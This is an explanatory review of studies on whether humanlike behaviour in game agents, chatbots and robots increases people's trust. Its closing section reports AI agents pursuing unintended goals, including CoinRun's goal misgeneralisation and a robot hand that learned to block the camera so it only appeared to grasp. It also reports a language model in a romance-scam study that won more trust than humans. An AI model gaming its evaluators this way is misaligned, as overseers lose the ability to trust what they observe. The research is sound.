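The score that a participant and an agent achieved together explains only about 4% of the variation in ratings. When a pair scored ten points higher, the participant rated the agent only about two points higher. Luck with the cards and the participant's own skill also affect the score, which probably weakens the correlation, but people clearly cared about more than the outcome of the games.

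The result for variety seems to contradict the argument that people like predictable partners. Siu and colleagues measured variety as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{a} p(a)\,\log p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of an agent's moves that are of type $a$, one of 20 types. An agent that always discards its first card has an entropy of 0, and one that uses every type equally often has an entropy of about 3. But an agent with varied moves can still be easy to predict in a given situation. For example, a sensible partner plays a card when it can and gives a hint when its partner needs one, so its moves vary over a whole game. Siu and colleagues expect that people would want much more repetitive partners in a task such as manufacturing.

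The measure of coordination, which is how much one player's move reveals about the partner's next move, is closer to predictability. Agents in the middle of the range received the highest ratings. The two agents with the most coordination were Any-Play and HolmesBot, a simple rule-based agent. Siu and colleagues suggest that these two relied on short-term coordination that people couldn't follow. An agent can be very predictable to a partner with access to its code without being predictable to anyone else.

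Obvious mistakes also seem to matter. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent had played a card, the agent should have known that the card was unplayable. In games between agents, such moves made up no more than 1.2% of any agent's turns. Siu and colleagues also calculate that an agent's rating falls by 9 points if it discards known playable cards one percentage point more often. However, the agents other than the random one differed in this rate by at most half a percentage point, so the estimate extends beyond the data.

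A competent human player would avoid these mistakes too, so an agent that avoids them becomes both more humanlike and more skilled. Siu and colleagues recommend training agents not to make moves that look like mistakes, or explaining the moves to people beforehand. When such a move is actually good, explaining it does no harm, but training the agent to avoid it might make the agent easier to trust and worse at the game. Siu and colleagues cite one such move by the Go program AlphaGo, which observers first took for an error and later saw as decisive.

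All of these correlations are seriously limited because each measurement, except the score with the participant, has only one value per agent. They therefore compare only seven agents, however many people rated them. The agents' properties were also so closely correlated that Siu and colleagues couldn't separate their effects statistically. For instance, the highly rated off-belief agents also scored higher with people than Other-Play and Any-Play did.

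### High ratings without human data

The off-belief agents were trained without any human games. In the first stage of off-belief learning, an agent learns to act on what it knows about the cards, without inferring anything from its partner's habits. In each later stage, it learns to play with a partner that behaves like the agent from the stage before. Siu and colleagues used agents from the first, second and fourth stages, and all three did well.

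An agent can therefore become a popular partner without copying human players, which counts against the idea that developers need human examples to earn people's trust. The result is weaker evidence about humanlike behaviour, because the study had no manipulation check asking participants how humanlike the agents were. Many participants had never played Hanabi before, and people may naturally take hints at face value in their first games. To these beginners, the off-belief agents could have seemed more human than SmartBot, which follows established conventions.

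Siu and colleagues' experiment also included no agents trained to imitate people, because the developers of those agents hadn't released them. One such agent had some of the best reported scores with human partners. The experiment can't show whether participants would have rated such an agent higher than the off-belief agents.

Kantack's own agent, Cyclone, shows that acting like a person and playing well with a person can require different behaviour. Cyclone chooses the move with the highest value

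$$V = \sum_i w_i h_i$$

where $h_i$ is usually the probability that the move causes event $i$, such as playing a playable card, and $w_i$ is the weight that the agent gives to that event. There are 12 such factors, and changing the weights changes the style of play.

Kantack first chose weights to reproduce his own decisions. The best version matched 64% of 376 recorded moves. It gives a weight of 1 to playing a playable card, −1 to playing an unplayable one and 0.1 to a safe discard. If a card has a 50% chance of being playable and no other factors apply, playing it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 and safely discarding another is worth 0.1, so this version discards. A version that Kantack trained by self-play has weights of 11, −1 and 0.8. For that version, playing is worth 5 and discarding 0.8, so it plays the card.

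Kantack then trained a third version to score well when playing with the humanlike one. It gives safe discards more than five times as much weight as its humanlike partner does. Kantack thinks it learned to do more of the discarding because it is better than a person at judging which cards to give up. This version won a competition in which 21 people played with seven agents, averaging 16.5 points, about 4 more than an off-belief agent.

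The winning agent had learned from a person's decisions, but it succeeded partly by behaving differently from that person. If players also trusted it more, developers would have a reason to train agents with models of people, without necessarily making the agents act like them. But the competition measured only scores, and Kantack had modelled only himself.

### A partner derived from human play

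Attig and colleagues compared a human partner with two artificial ones while testing their questionnaires on cooperation. Each of 94 students played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. Piers's rules came from the way people play. Rainbow had learned by playing with Piers. The average ratings, from 1 to 6, were:

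| Rating | Human | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativity of the partner | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Predictability (one question from the cooperativity scale) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Sense of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The player's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

At first sight, these results strongly support humanlike behaviour. The agent derived from human play was rated close to a real person, and the other agent was more than a point behind on each rating of the partner. None of the questions was about trust, but people would presumably be reluctant to rely on a partner they found uncooperative and hard to predict.

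Skill could explain much of the gap between the two agents. An agent that has trained with a single partner typically makes more mistakes and loses more games with other partners, and Attig and colleagues chose Rainbow expecting people to rate it poorly. That choice suited a test of whether a questionnaire can distinguish good partners from bad ones, but it means Piers and Rainbow aren't a matched pair. Ratings of cooperativity also correlated more strongly with ratings of competence than with ratings of warmth (0.67 versus 0.43 for Rainbow).

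Players rated their own contribution about equally with all three partners. With Rainbow, players who rated the agent as less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (a correlation of −0.36). This looks a little like blaming the partner for a bad game, in which case part of Rainbow's low rating reflects the game's outcome.

Predictability may also explain Rainbow's poor ratings, but it can't explain the human's small advantage over Piers, because players found those two equally predictable. That advantage might come from the partner's label as human or artificial, which players learned after playing but before filling in the questionnaires. As in the motorway simulator, the belief that a human was responsible could have added a few tenths of a point. Asking for the ratings before revealing the partner would have removed this possibility. The label can't explain the much larger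 gap between Piers and Rainbow, since players rated both knowing they were artificial.

### When skill looks human

Judges of the robot hands often found a hand less human because it failed, and skill may affect impressions of game-playing agents in the same way. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) had 15 people play against three kinds of computer-controlled team in a shooting game where two teams of two fought to hold a zone.

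One kind of team used a language model to choose a tactic for each agent about twice a second, such as defending the zone or retreating to recover health, and separate learned programs carried out the tactics. A second kind followed hand-written rules. The third consisted of agents that had each learned the whole game without separate tactics.

Nine players picked the team with the language model as the most humanlike, five picked the agents that had learned everything at once, and one picked the rule-based team. Hösch and colleagues report p = 0.027 for this split, although a standard chi-squared test gives about 0.04. The team with the language model also had the highest average skill rating and won most often against people, in 25.6% of games.

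The other two teams complicate the pattern. The rule-based team won 13.3% of its games against people and the agents that had learned everything at once won 1.1%, yet players rated the second team as more humanlike and more skilled. Ratings of human-likeness therefore matched ratings of skill but not actual results. One reason may be that the second team was good at eliminating opponents, the most visible part of the game. In matches between computer teams, its agents eliminated about two opponents for each time they were eliminated, while the rule-based agents were eliminated more than twice for each opponent they eliminated.

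The ratings can't show which impression came first. A player might think an agent is humanlike because it seems skilled, or the reverse. Some explanations for the votes are consistent with either order, such as the comment that agents used health packs when they were low on health. Other comments were about opponents that adapted to the player, which is closer to what could matter in a partner. Nobody rated trust, and the agents were opponents, so players had no reason to rely on them.

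Matching agents on win rate may therefore not be enough. Two agents could win equally often while one looks more skilled, and people could trust that one more whether or not they find it humanlike.

### Changing only the decisions

In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 62 participants worked with an artificial partner to herd spherical cows into the middle of a field. The partners all used the same model of human movement to approach a cow and drive it in, and differed only in how they decided which cow to go after next. This is a much narrower change than in Hanabi, where replacing one agent with another usually changes almost everything about how the partner plays.

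The first partner followed rules derived from people's choices. Its rules favoured cows that were far from the other player and required only a small change of direction around the field. If two cows were nearly in line with the centre, it started with the further one and collected the other on the way. The second partner learned by self-play. The third, which bin Kamruddin and colleagues call human-sensitive, had the same kind of neural network and the same rewards as the second, but trained alongside the rule-based partner. Comparing the two learned partners is unusually clean because they differed only in their training partner.

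The researchers compared each partner's choices and routes with recordings of two people playing together. The rule-based partner's routes overlapped most with typical human routes, scoring 0.07 higher than the human-sensitive partner's and 0.12 higher than the self-play partner's on a scale from 0 to 1. With five cows, the partners' choices ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller. With three or four cows, the two learned partners' choices didn't differ significantly in how humanlike they were.

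These measurements confirm that the partners behaved differently, but participants didn't say whether they noticed or which partner they would trust. Participants' own routes were about equally typical whichever partner they had. They may have adapted to the less humanlike partners without much trouble, or the differences may have been too small to affect how they played.

One result hinted at a difference in reliance. With five cows, participants made less typical choices when their partner was the human-sensitive agent than when it was the rule-based one (p = 0.04). bin Kamruddin and colleagues speculate that these participants saw the human-sensitive agent as very capable and let it choose the targets. If so, people relied more on the less humanlike of those two partners.

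## Results with chatbots

A chatbot does almost everything through conversation, so making it more humanlike usually means changing how it words its answers, how fast it replies and what it asks in return. Most experiments change these features without changing the underlying model. Participants usually know they are talking to a machine, so chatbots are a good way to test whether a humanlike manner increases trust when no one is deceived.

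### What makes a chatbot seem human

The largest test is a pair of experiments by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, which together had 3,500 participants. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Almost 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, even though they knew it was an AI and it had been instructed not to claim to be human.

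Participants also rated the chatbot on specific qualities and described in their own words what had made it seem human or not. The two kinds of answer were very different:

| Quality | Rated the chatbot as having it | Mentioned it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 78% | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | 75% | under 0.5% |

When people used their own words, 32% mentioned how well the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, 23% how fast it replied and 18% whether it seemed authentic. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that asking people whether a chatbot is conscious gives them the idea. If so, a questionnaire about consciousness is a poor manipulation check, because hardly anyone was thinking about consciousness during the chat.

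The percentages for unprompted answers are approximate. A language model sorted the answers into 38 categories. When two of the researchers sorted a sample of 100 themselves, their average agreement was only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rare categories lowered that average, so the percentages for the most common reasons are probably more reliable.

Some of these reasons would justify trust in any system. A chatbot that understands what someone means is more useful to them, whether or not it resembles a person.

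### A more humanlike chatbot and the same amount of trust

In the second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues built four versions of the chatbot and assigned 2,400 people in six countries to one each. They varied two sets of features:

- **Design characteristics:** The humanlike setting had a name such as Alex, a human emoji as its picture, an informal tone, and replies that varied in length and speed. The mechanical setting had a robot emoji and fast, neutral, consistent replies.
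- **Conversational sociability:** In the high setting, the chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. In the low setting, it was factual and concentrated on the task.

The version with both humanlike settings was rated 0.386 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the version with neither (95% interval 0.251 to 0.522). Design characteristics alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone added 0.181, so the two effects seem to be additive. Ratings of competence, intelligence and consciousness didn't change significantly.

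Participants then played the trust game with the chatbot. The amounts they entrusted to the most and least humanlike versions were almost identical, differing by 0.002 standard deviations (p = 0.97). An equivalence test put the true difference below 0.20 standard deviations, the smallest difference the researchers considered important. Self-reported trust didn't rise significantly across the whole sample either.

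People did send more messages to the most humanlike version, by about 0.25 standard deviations. This is weak evidence of a better relationship, because a chatbot that asks follow-up questions invites replies. The extra messages could still affect reliance eventually, since someone who talks to a chatbot more has more chances to ask it for advice.

### How much the null result rules out

Each version had about 600 people. The 95% confidence interval for this redesign's effect on the trust game, calculated from the published figures, is roughly −0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations, so a large effect is very unlikely.

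The result is less decisive about whether perceived human-likeness causes trust, because the redesign changed perceptions only modestly. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so a rise of 0.386 is about 0.32 standard deviations. If the redesign affected trust only by making the chatbot seem more human, the strength of that link is

$$\text{link} = \frac{\text{change in trust}}{\text{change in perceived human-likeness}}$$

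At the top of the confidence interval, the link is 0.12/0.32, or a little under 0.4, so the data are compatible with anything from no link to a moderately strong one. The 0.20 limit in the equivalence test was more lenient, since it would allow a link of about 0.6. These results give a clear answer on whether a name and a friendly tone increase trust, but not on whether seeing a machine as human does.

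Stronger manipulations are possible. *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism* reports an experiment on health chatbots in which humanlike wording raised ratings of human-likeness from 3.76 to 4.83, though on a longer scale. Each participant saw several versions, which makes differences easier to notice. The humanlike wording also made the chatbots seem more likeable and friendly by about as much, so a rise in trust would have been hard to attribute to human-likeness alone.

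The trust game may also have been a poor match for the conversation, since people learn little about how a chatbot will divide points by chatting with it about recipes. The researchers told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, and anyone who believed this should have expected nothing back, however friendly the chatbot had been. These objections apply less to the questionnaire, which covered trust in general and whether the chatbot's information was correct, and those answers didn't show an overall increase in trust either.

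All four versions also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that is sociable by default. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test conservative, and that the results may not apply to other models or to conversations about money, health or a personal crisis. They had planned to register their analysis plan publicly before collecting data, but an upload problem prevented it. All four researchers did the work at Google, which sells chatbots, although they state that the company had no role in the design or analysis.

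The researchers suggest that trust stayed the same because people's views of the chatbot's competence and goals stayed the same. On this explanation, human-likeness increases trust only when people also see the agent as competent and on their side. This fits the ratings, but the experiment didn't test it because none of the four versions was designed to seem more competent. An experiment could test it by comparing a humanlike and a mechanical version that both explain their reasoning well.

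### Brazil, Japan and the problem of small groups

The overall result could hide opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, the humanlike versions increased people's self-reported trust in the AI, their wish to use it again and their tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but low sociability reduced all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with humanlike machines and quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

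A simpler possibility is that the Japanese chatbot with low sociability lost trust because it seemed rude, rather than because it was too humanlike. The humanlike design included an informal tone, so this version was casual without being warm. A stranger who talks like that can seem rude, and Japanese marks politeness in its grammar more than Portuguese does.

In the manipulation check, separate analyses for each country found that the most humanlike version significantly increased anthropomorphism only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. The increase wasn't significant in Japan, Egypt or India, although the paper's abstract describes a reliable increase in all the countries. This makes the Japanese result even harder to explain by human-likeness, which can't have reduced trust if Japanese participants didn't see the chatbot as more human.

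Both findings could also be due to chance. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences of 0.4 standard deviations or more. Comparisons between two countries are noisier. The effects in Brazil and Japan would have to differ by nearly 0.6 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers also made 108 estimates, covering three effects on six outcomes in six countries. If none of the effects were real, about five estimates would still be significant at the 5% level. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and warn against drawing firm conclusions about any country, though they state in their abstract that the effects depend on culture.

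In *Bridging the trust gap*, Gupta and Chauhan (2026) pooled correlations from 40 publications on chatbots and found that anthropomorphism had a stronger positive relationship with trust in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and a weaker one in more individualistic countries. This doesn't fit the Japanese result well. But "Eastern" covers very different countries, and the pooled studies mostly measured whether people who saw a chatbot as humanlike also trusted it, rather than whether redesigning the chatbot changed their trust.

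The first of the two experiments with GPT-4o suggests that people in some countries are more inclined than others to see a chatbot as humanlike. Average ratings of human-likeness were 3.98 in a group of six countries that included Brazil, India and Nigeria, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. That gap is almost twice the effect of the redesign. Some of it might reflect how readily people choose the top of a rating scale, or how natural GPT-4o sounds in each language.

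### A financial adviser called David

Investment advice has higher stakes than a chat about food. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) asked 1,256 people, mostly Americans, to consult a simulated financial adviser about investing their savings. The adviser had either a human photo or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a code number, and either a friendly style with small talk or a procedural one, which made eight conditions.

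According to their abstract, anthropomorphism increased both cognitive trust (confidence in the adviser's competence and reliability) and affective trust (the feeling that the adviser cares), which in turn made following the advice seem less risky. This seems at first to contradict the null result from the trust game.

But the randomised changes to the adviser had no significant effect on average cognitive trust (p = 0.60) or affective trust (p = 0.28) across the eight conditions. They did make the adviser seem more human, with ratings 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale for the fully humanlike version than for the fully mechanical one. This difference came mostly from the style of conversation, and the name David had practically no effect.

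People who rated the adviser as more humanlike trusted it more, whichever version they had seen. These ratings correlated at 0.39 with cognitive trust and 0.59 with affective trust. Reani and colleagues argue that perceived human-likeness is the better predictor, because two people can see the same photo and experience it differently. That may be true, but they randomised the photo, not how humanlike people found the adviser, so this part of the study has the weaknesses of a survey.

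Perceived risk is more complicated again. One set of their regression results separates the relationship between perceived human-likeness and risk into a direct part and a part that goes through cognitive trust:

$$0.154 + 0.218 \times (-0.320) \approx 0.084$$

Each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with 0.218 points more cognitive trust, and each point of cognitive trust with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Through trust, then, each point of human-likeness was associated with a 0.070-point reduction in perceived risk. But among people with the same cognitive trust, each point of human-likeness was associated with a 0.154-point increase in the perceived risk of the adviser's advice. This increase outweighs the reduction through trust, so overall, people who saw the adviser as more human thought the investment slightly riskier.

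The direct part was strongest among people who said they knew a lot about finance. Reani and colleagues suggest that these people may take emotional language as a sign of weaker analysis or a sales pitch. Among people who said they knew little, the direct part was close to zero and the path through cognitive trust was strongest. If these relationships were causal, a humanlike adviser would reassure mainly the people least able to check its advice.

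Participants in the experiment didn't invest any money, and the researchers measured the perceived risk of the recommendation but not its actual risk. Even a clear drop in perceived risk therefore wouldn't have shown whether trust had become better or worse calibrated.

### When people think the machine is a person

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of online romance scams, provides stronger evidence that conversation can build trust. Volunteers exchanged messages with two partners for seven days. They believed both were people, but one was a language model. The 22 participants who completed the study trusted the model more than the person overall (p = 0.007). When each partner suggested installing a harmless app, 46% of participants followed the model's suggestion and 18% followed the person's.

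Participants believed both partners were human, so the label can't explain the difference. The partners' behaviour probably can, but it isn't clear that the model did better by acting more like a person. Participants described it as attentive, positive and a very good listener, and they sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal work. The model may have earned trust by being more patient than most people would be.

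The study is too small to support firm conclusions. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study withdrew, and the participants came from one university's community and networks. The difference between the two partners was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and was not significant for how reliable the partner seemed (p = 0.08). The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which could account for part of the difference in installations.

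*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies in which 492 people took part in a text version of a procedure that helps strangers become close quickly. The AI's answers created more closeness than human answers in emotionally engaging conversations, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. Closeness isn't trust, but if trust follows the same pattern, a company that tells its users they are talking to an AI would lose the advantage that Gressel and colleagues found.

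### What the pooled studies find

The most useful meta-analysis for this question compares machines with people directly. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined studies in which an agent and a human partner performed equally well. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, and a negative number means a lower value for the agent:

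| Response | Difference | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Self-reported trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Perceived likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Generous or helpful behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |

People thought less of the agents in several ways but relied on them about as much as on people. This is evidence against the idea that humanlike behaviour increases trust by removing a suspicion of machines. If an equally capable machine already gets nearly as much trust as a person on average, there is little suspicion to remove. However, more than half of the variation in both trust results came from differences between the studies rather than sampling error, so the gap between trust in people and trust in machines may be larger in some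 settings, such as the simulated motorway where passengers preferred a human driver.

The gap in perceived competence between the agent and the person was 0.61 in studies where they looked different and 0.17 in studies where they looked the same. A humanlike appearance might therefore make an agent seem more competent. But the two groups of studies used different tasks, and agents with robot bodies did worse than virtual ones, so appearance may not be the cause.

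Meta-analyses that compare more and less humanlike agents usually report more favourable results. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025), in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between humanlike features and trust. The correlation was stronger for agents without a physical body and when people interacted with agents remotely. *Talking body*, a study of voices and bodies, describes two earlier meta-analyses with positive results. One covered 78 studies of robots and found a medium-sized effect on trust, and the other covered 108 samples of robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service.

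Some individual experiments do find an effect on trust. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, a paper on medical chatbots, describes an experiment in which empathic replies made a chatbot seem warmer, which led to more trust. The benefit was smaller when the empathy seemed insincere. But a patient may reasonably want empathy from a medical adviser, so this result is about kindness as much as human-likeness.

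### Why correlations are larger than experimental effects

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, reports mixed results from experiments on anthropomorphism. A mismatch between an agent's voice and appearance didn't affect trusting behaviour, and humanlike explanations produced no more trust than other kinds. By contrast, the review's one anthropomorphism study of long-term use found that people who saw their voice assistant as more human also trusted its integrity more.

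One reason for the contrast is people's general attitude to AI. Enthusiasts may call chatbots both humanlike and trustworthy, while sceptics call them neither. Suppose enthusiasm correlates at 0.60 with ratings of human-likeness and at 0.65 with trust, and human-likeness has no effect on trust. The two ratings will still have a correlation of 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39, the same as Reani and colleagues found for cognitive trust. Random assignment removes this problem because it puts enthusiasts and sceptics into every group.

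Trust can also lead people to see an assistant as humanlike. Someone whose assistant has given good answers for a year may start to think of it as a person. People who distrusted their assistant have probably stopped using it, so a survey of users would miss them. A single questionnaire can't show whether trust or perceived human-likeness came first. Overlapping questions also add to the correlation, because "intelligent" or "understands me" could count towards either human-likeness or trust.

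Another reason, unrelated to bias, is that a new name and a friendlier style only slightly change the average person's opinion of a chatbot. A correlation compares people across the whole range of opinions, from those who see a chatbot as a tool to those who see it as a friend. In the financial experiment, opinions of the fully mechanical and fully humanlike advisers differed by 0.35 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation of 0.39 were causal, cognitive trust would rise by only 0.39 × 0.35, or about 0.14 standard deviations. With roughly 157 people in each of those two conditions, the experiment had only about a one in four chance of detecting such a difference.

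The surveys and experiments therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. Seeing a machine as human might still increase trust somewhat, and the experiments are too weak to rule this out. The experimental figure is more relevant to developers, because they can choose a chatbot's manner but not how people perceive it. On present evidence, a more humanlike manner probably increases trust only slightly, and may not increase it at all.

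### Voices, video and assistants that act

Text may be a weak test of humanlike behaviour, since a voice or a face gives people more to respond to. The most recent experiment on this question, reported in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (Huo, Li and Lin, 2026), used video. In it, 536 people in China watched an AI presenter give advice about sleep. Half saw a presenter that looked more realistic, gestured and spoke in a more personal way, and half saw a plainer one. Both videos had the same medical content and were labelled as AI-generated.

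The more humanlike presenter gave people a stronger sense of being with someone. People who felt this more strongly also found the presenter more credible, and those who found it more credible trusted the information more. The presenter had no significant direct effect on trust, but its indirect effect through these two steps was significant.

This doesn't mean that overall trust stayed the same, because the direct effect excludes any effect through the other steps. The indirect effect doesn't prove a benefit either. Huo and colleagues randomised only the presenter and measured presence, credibility and trust together after the video, so the last two steps could reflect a general liking for AI, as in the financial experiment. The videos also differed in length, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of voice, gesture, wording and duration.

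Voices can also raise trust that an agent hasn't earned. *Talking body* describes an experiment in which a voice that sounded as if the speaker was smiling increased trust, and kept it higher even when people had evidence that the agent wasn't trustworthy. Developers hope for lasting effects like this one, but here people's trust was badly calibrated to the agent's trustworthiness.

Time may also matter. According to research reviewed in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, chatbots that act like friends gain emotional trust faster at first, while those that act like servants gain reliance more slowly, by showing that they can do the job. A four-minute chat or a single video would capture only the early emotional trust.

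There is much less evidence about assistants that act for their users. The study of students using OpenClaw compared different tasks rather than more and less humanlike versions of the agent. Humanlike behaviour in such an assistant could include more than a friendly tone. For example, a considerate human assistant would show someone an important email before sending it, and OpenClaw failed to do this. An assistant that asked first would be both more humanlike and safer to use. To find out which of these qualities people trusted, an experimenter would also need to test a version that asked in plainly mechanical language.

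## How humanlike behaviour can hide a wrong objective

An assistant that asks before sending an email is both more humanlike and safer, but the two don't always go together. An assistant could ask politely about every email and still recommend the hotels that pay its developer a commission. Researchers call an agent misaligned when it pursues a different objective from the one its users or developers intended. People who judge an agent by how familiar its behaviour looks may trust a misaligned one more than they should.

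### Human movements in the service of any reward

The gripping hand shows how this could happen. Its training uses recordings of people to limit which movements it can make, and a separate reward to determine what it uses them for. A wrong reward would change which movement scores best, but all the available movements would still be humanlike.

Suppose a care home wants a robot that opens doors for its residents, and the developer rewards it for every door it opens. The robot learns to open the medicine cupboard and the door to the cellar stairs as well. With MAQ, it would grip, turn and pull those handles just as it does at a bedroom door. The fault lies in its choice of doors, so a visitor would see the same careful movement each time and couldn't tell from the robot's grip which doors it will open. This can happen without the robot concealing anything.

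The separation isn't complete, because the people in the recordings were trying to open a door and their movements reflect some of that purpose. A segment that begins at the handle, for example, will usually turn it. The longer the segments are, the less freedom the reward has to shape what the hand does. The gripping hand chooses among 16 entries about 22 times in an attempt, which allows 16²², or roughly 3 × 10²⁶, different sequences. Most of them probably achieve nothing, but the hand still has plenty of room to reach for the wrong thing or stop too early. If a single segment lasted for the whole attempt, the hand could do little more than repeat what people had done, and a wrong reward would have much less effect.

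Guo and colleagues trained their agents only on rewards that matched the task, so the claim that MAQ would pursue a wrong reward with natural movements is inferred from how the method works, not from an experiment. Their results do show that humanlike movements are a poor guide to what an agent achieves. When they combined MAQ with two other learning algorithms on the hammer task, the agents' commands to the hand scored 0.92 and 0.91 for similarity to people's, but neither agent ever drove in the nail. The agents lacked skill and did not have a wrong objective, but someone who had seen only their commands would have had no reason to expect them to fail.

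### How much a natural movement should reassure people

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which humanlike behaviour should change an observer's confidence in an agent. If $S$ means that the agent's objective is sound, $U$ that it is unsound and $B$ that the agent behaves like a person, then

$$P(S \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(B \mid S)\,P(S) + P(B \mid U)\,P(U)}$$

Suppose an observer is 90% confident that an agent's objective is sound before seeing the agent move. If agents with sound and unsound objectives are equally likely to behave like people, with a probability of 0.8 for each, seeing humanlike behaviour leaves the observer's confidence unchanged at 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. If the probability is 0.8 for sound objectives and only 0.4 for unsound ones, confidence rises to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.04) = 0.947, which cuts the observer's doubt almost in half.

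The second pair of numbers might be realistic for agents that learn from reward alone. Such an agent may well move strangely while exploiting a flaw in its reward, and the strange movement would then be a useful warning. With these numbers, an observer who saw an agent behave unlike a person should lower their confidence from 0.90 to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.06) = 0.75.

Training for human-likeness moves the probabilities towards the first case, because it makes an agent move like a person whatever its objective. If the probabilities became 0.98 and 0.95, humanlike behaviour would raise confidence only from 0.90 to 0.903. Observers would also lose most of the warnings, since few agents of either kind would still move strangely. A firm grip on the handle is therefore better evidence in an agent that discovered it alone than in one trained to move like a person.

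This calculation is about objectives, not skill. A firm grip may be good evidence that the hand can open a stiff lock, but that is not reassuring if the hand is opening the wrong locks.

### Running past the coin

Even very natural behaviour can't show whether an agent's objective is sound if an unsound objective would produce the same behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. It gets 10 points only for reaching the coin, so the reward was exactly what the researchers wanted. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

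When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies and obstacles skilfully. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

Their formal definition uses the same reasoning as the calculation above. If $\tau$ is a recording of what the agent did, the probability of each possible objective $R$ after seeing it is

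$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the probability before seeing it. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the right" predict the same run, so an observer could watch thousands of successful attempts without learning which objective the agent has. A level with the coin in the middle is far more informative. Suppose an agent that wanted the coin would run past it 5% of the time, and one that wanted to go right would do so 90% of the time. For an observer who was 90% confident in the agent, seeing it run past the coin once should reduce that confidence to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.09), or one third.

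The same thing happened in other games. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent earned points only for opening chests, and during training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it still collected every key it could find before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

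In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variety. An agent trained to find cheese in one corner kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent called ACE kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, and reportedly came to pursue it without further information about rewards.

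The first two remedies require somebody to think of the ambiguity in advance, which is easy when the possible objectives are reaching a coin and reaching the right-hand side of a screen. Human examples don't remove this need. If every recording shows a person collecting a coin at the far right, the recordings fit both objectives, just as the reward does. Similarly, the 25 recordings of people opening a door include no doors that should stay shut. A care home would need to include some of these doors in training, or at least in testing.

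The experiments by Langosco and colleagues are evidence that skilled, sensible-looking behaviour can conceal an unintended objective. This part of the argument doesn't depend on human-likeness. The researchers didn't try to make their agents humanlike or ask anyone whether they trusted them.

### A hand that only seemed to grasp

The problem can be worse when the reward comes from people's judgements, because an agent can then earn reward by appearing to do the task correctly. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes a method, developed with DeepMind, for teaching agents tasks that are hard to specify. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A program estimates which reward would best explain the person's choices, and the agent trains on that reward. The person then compares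 new pairs of clips, chosen where the estimate is least certain. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

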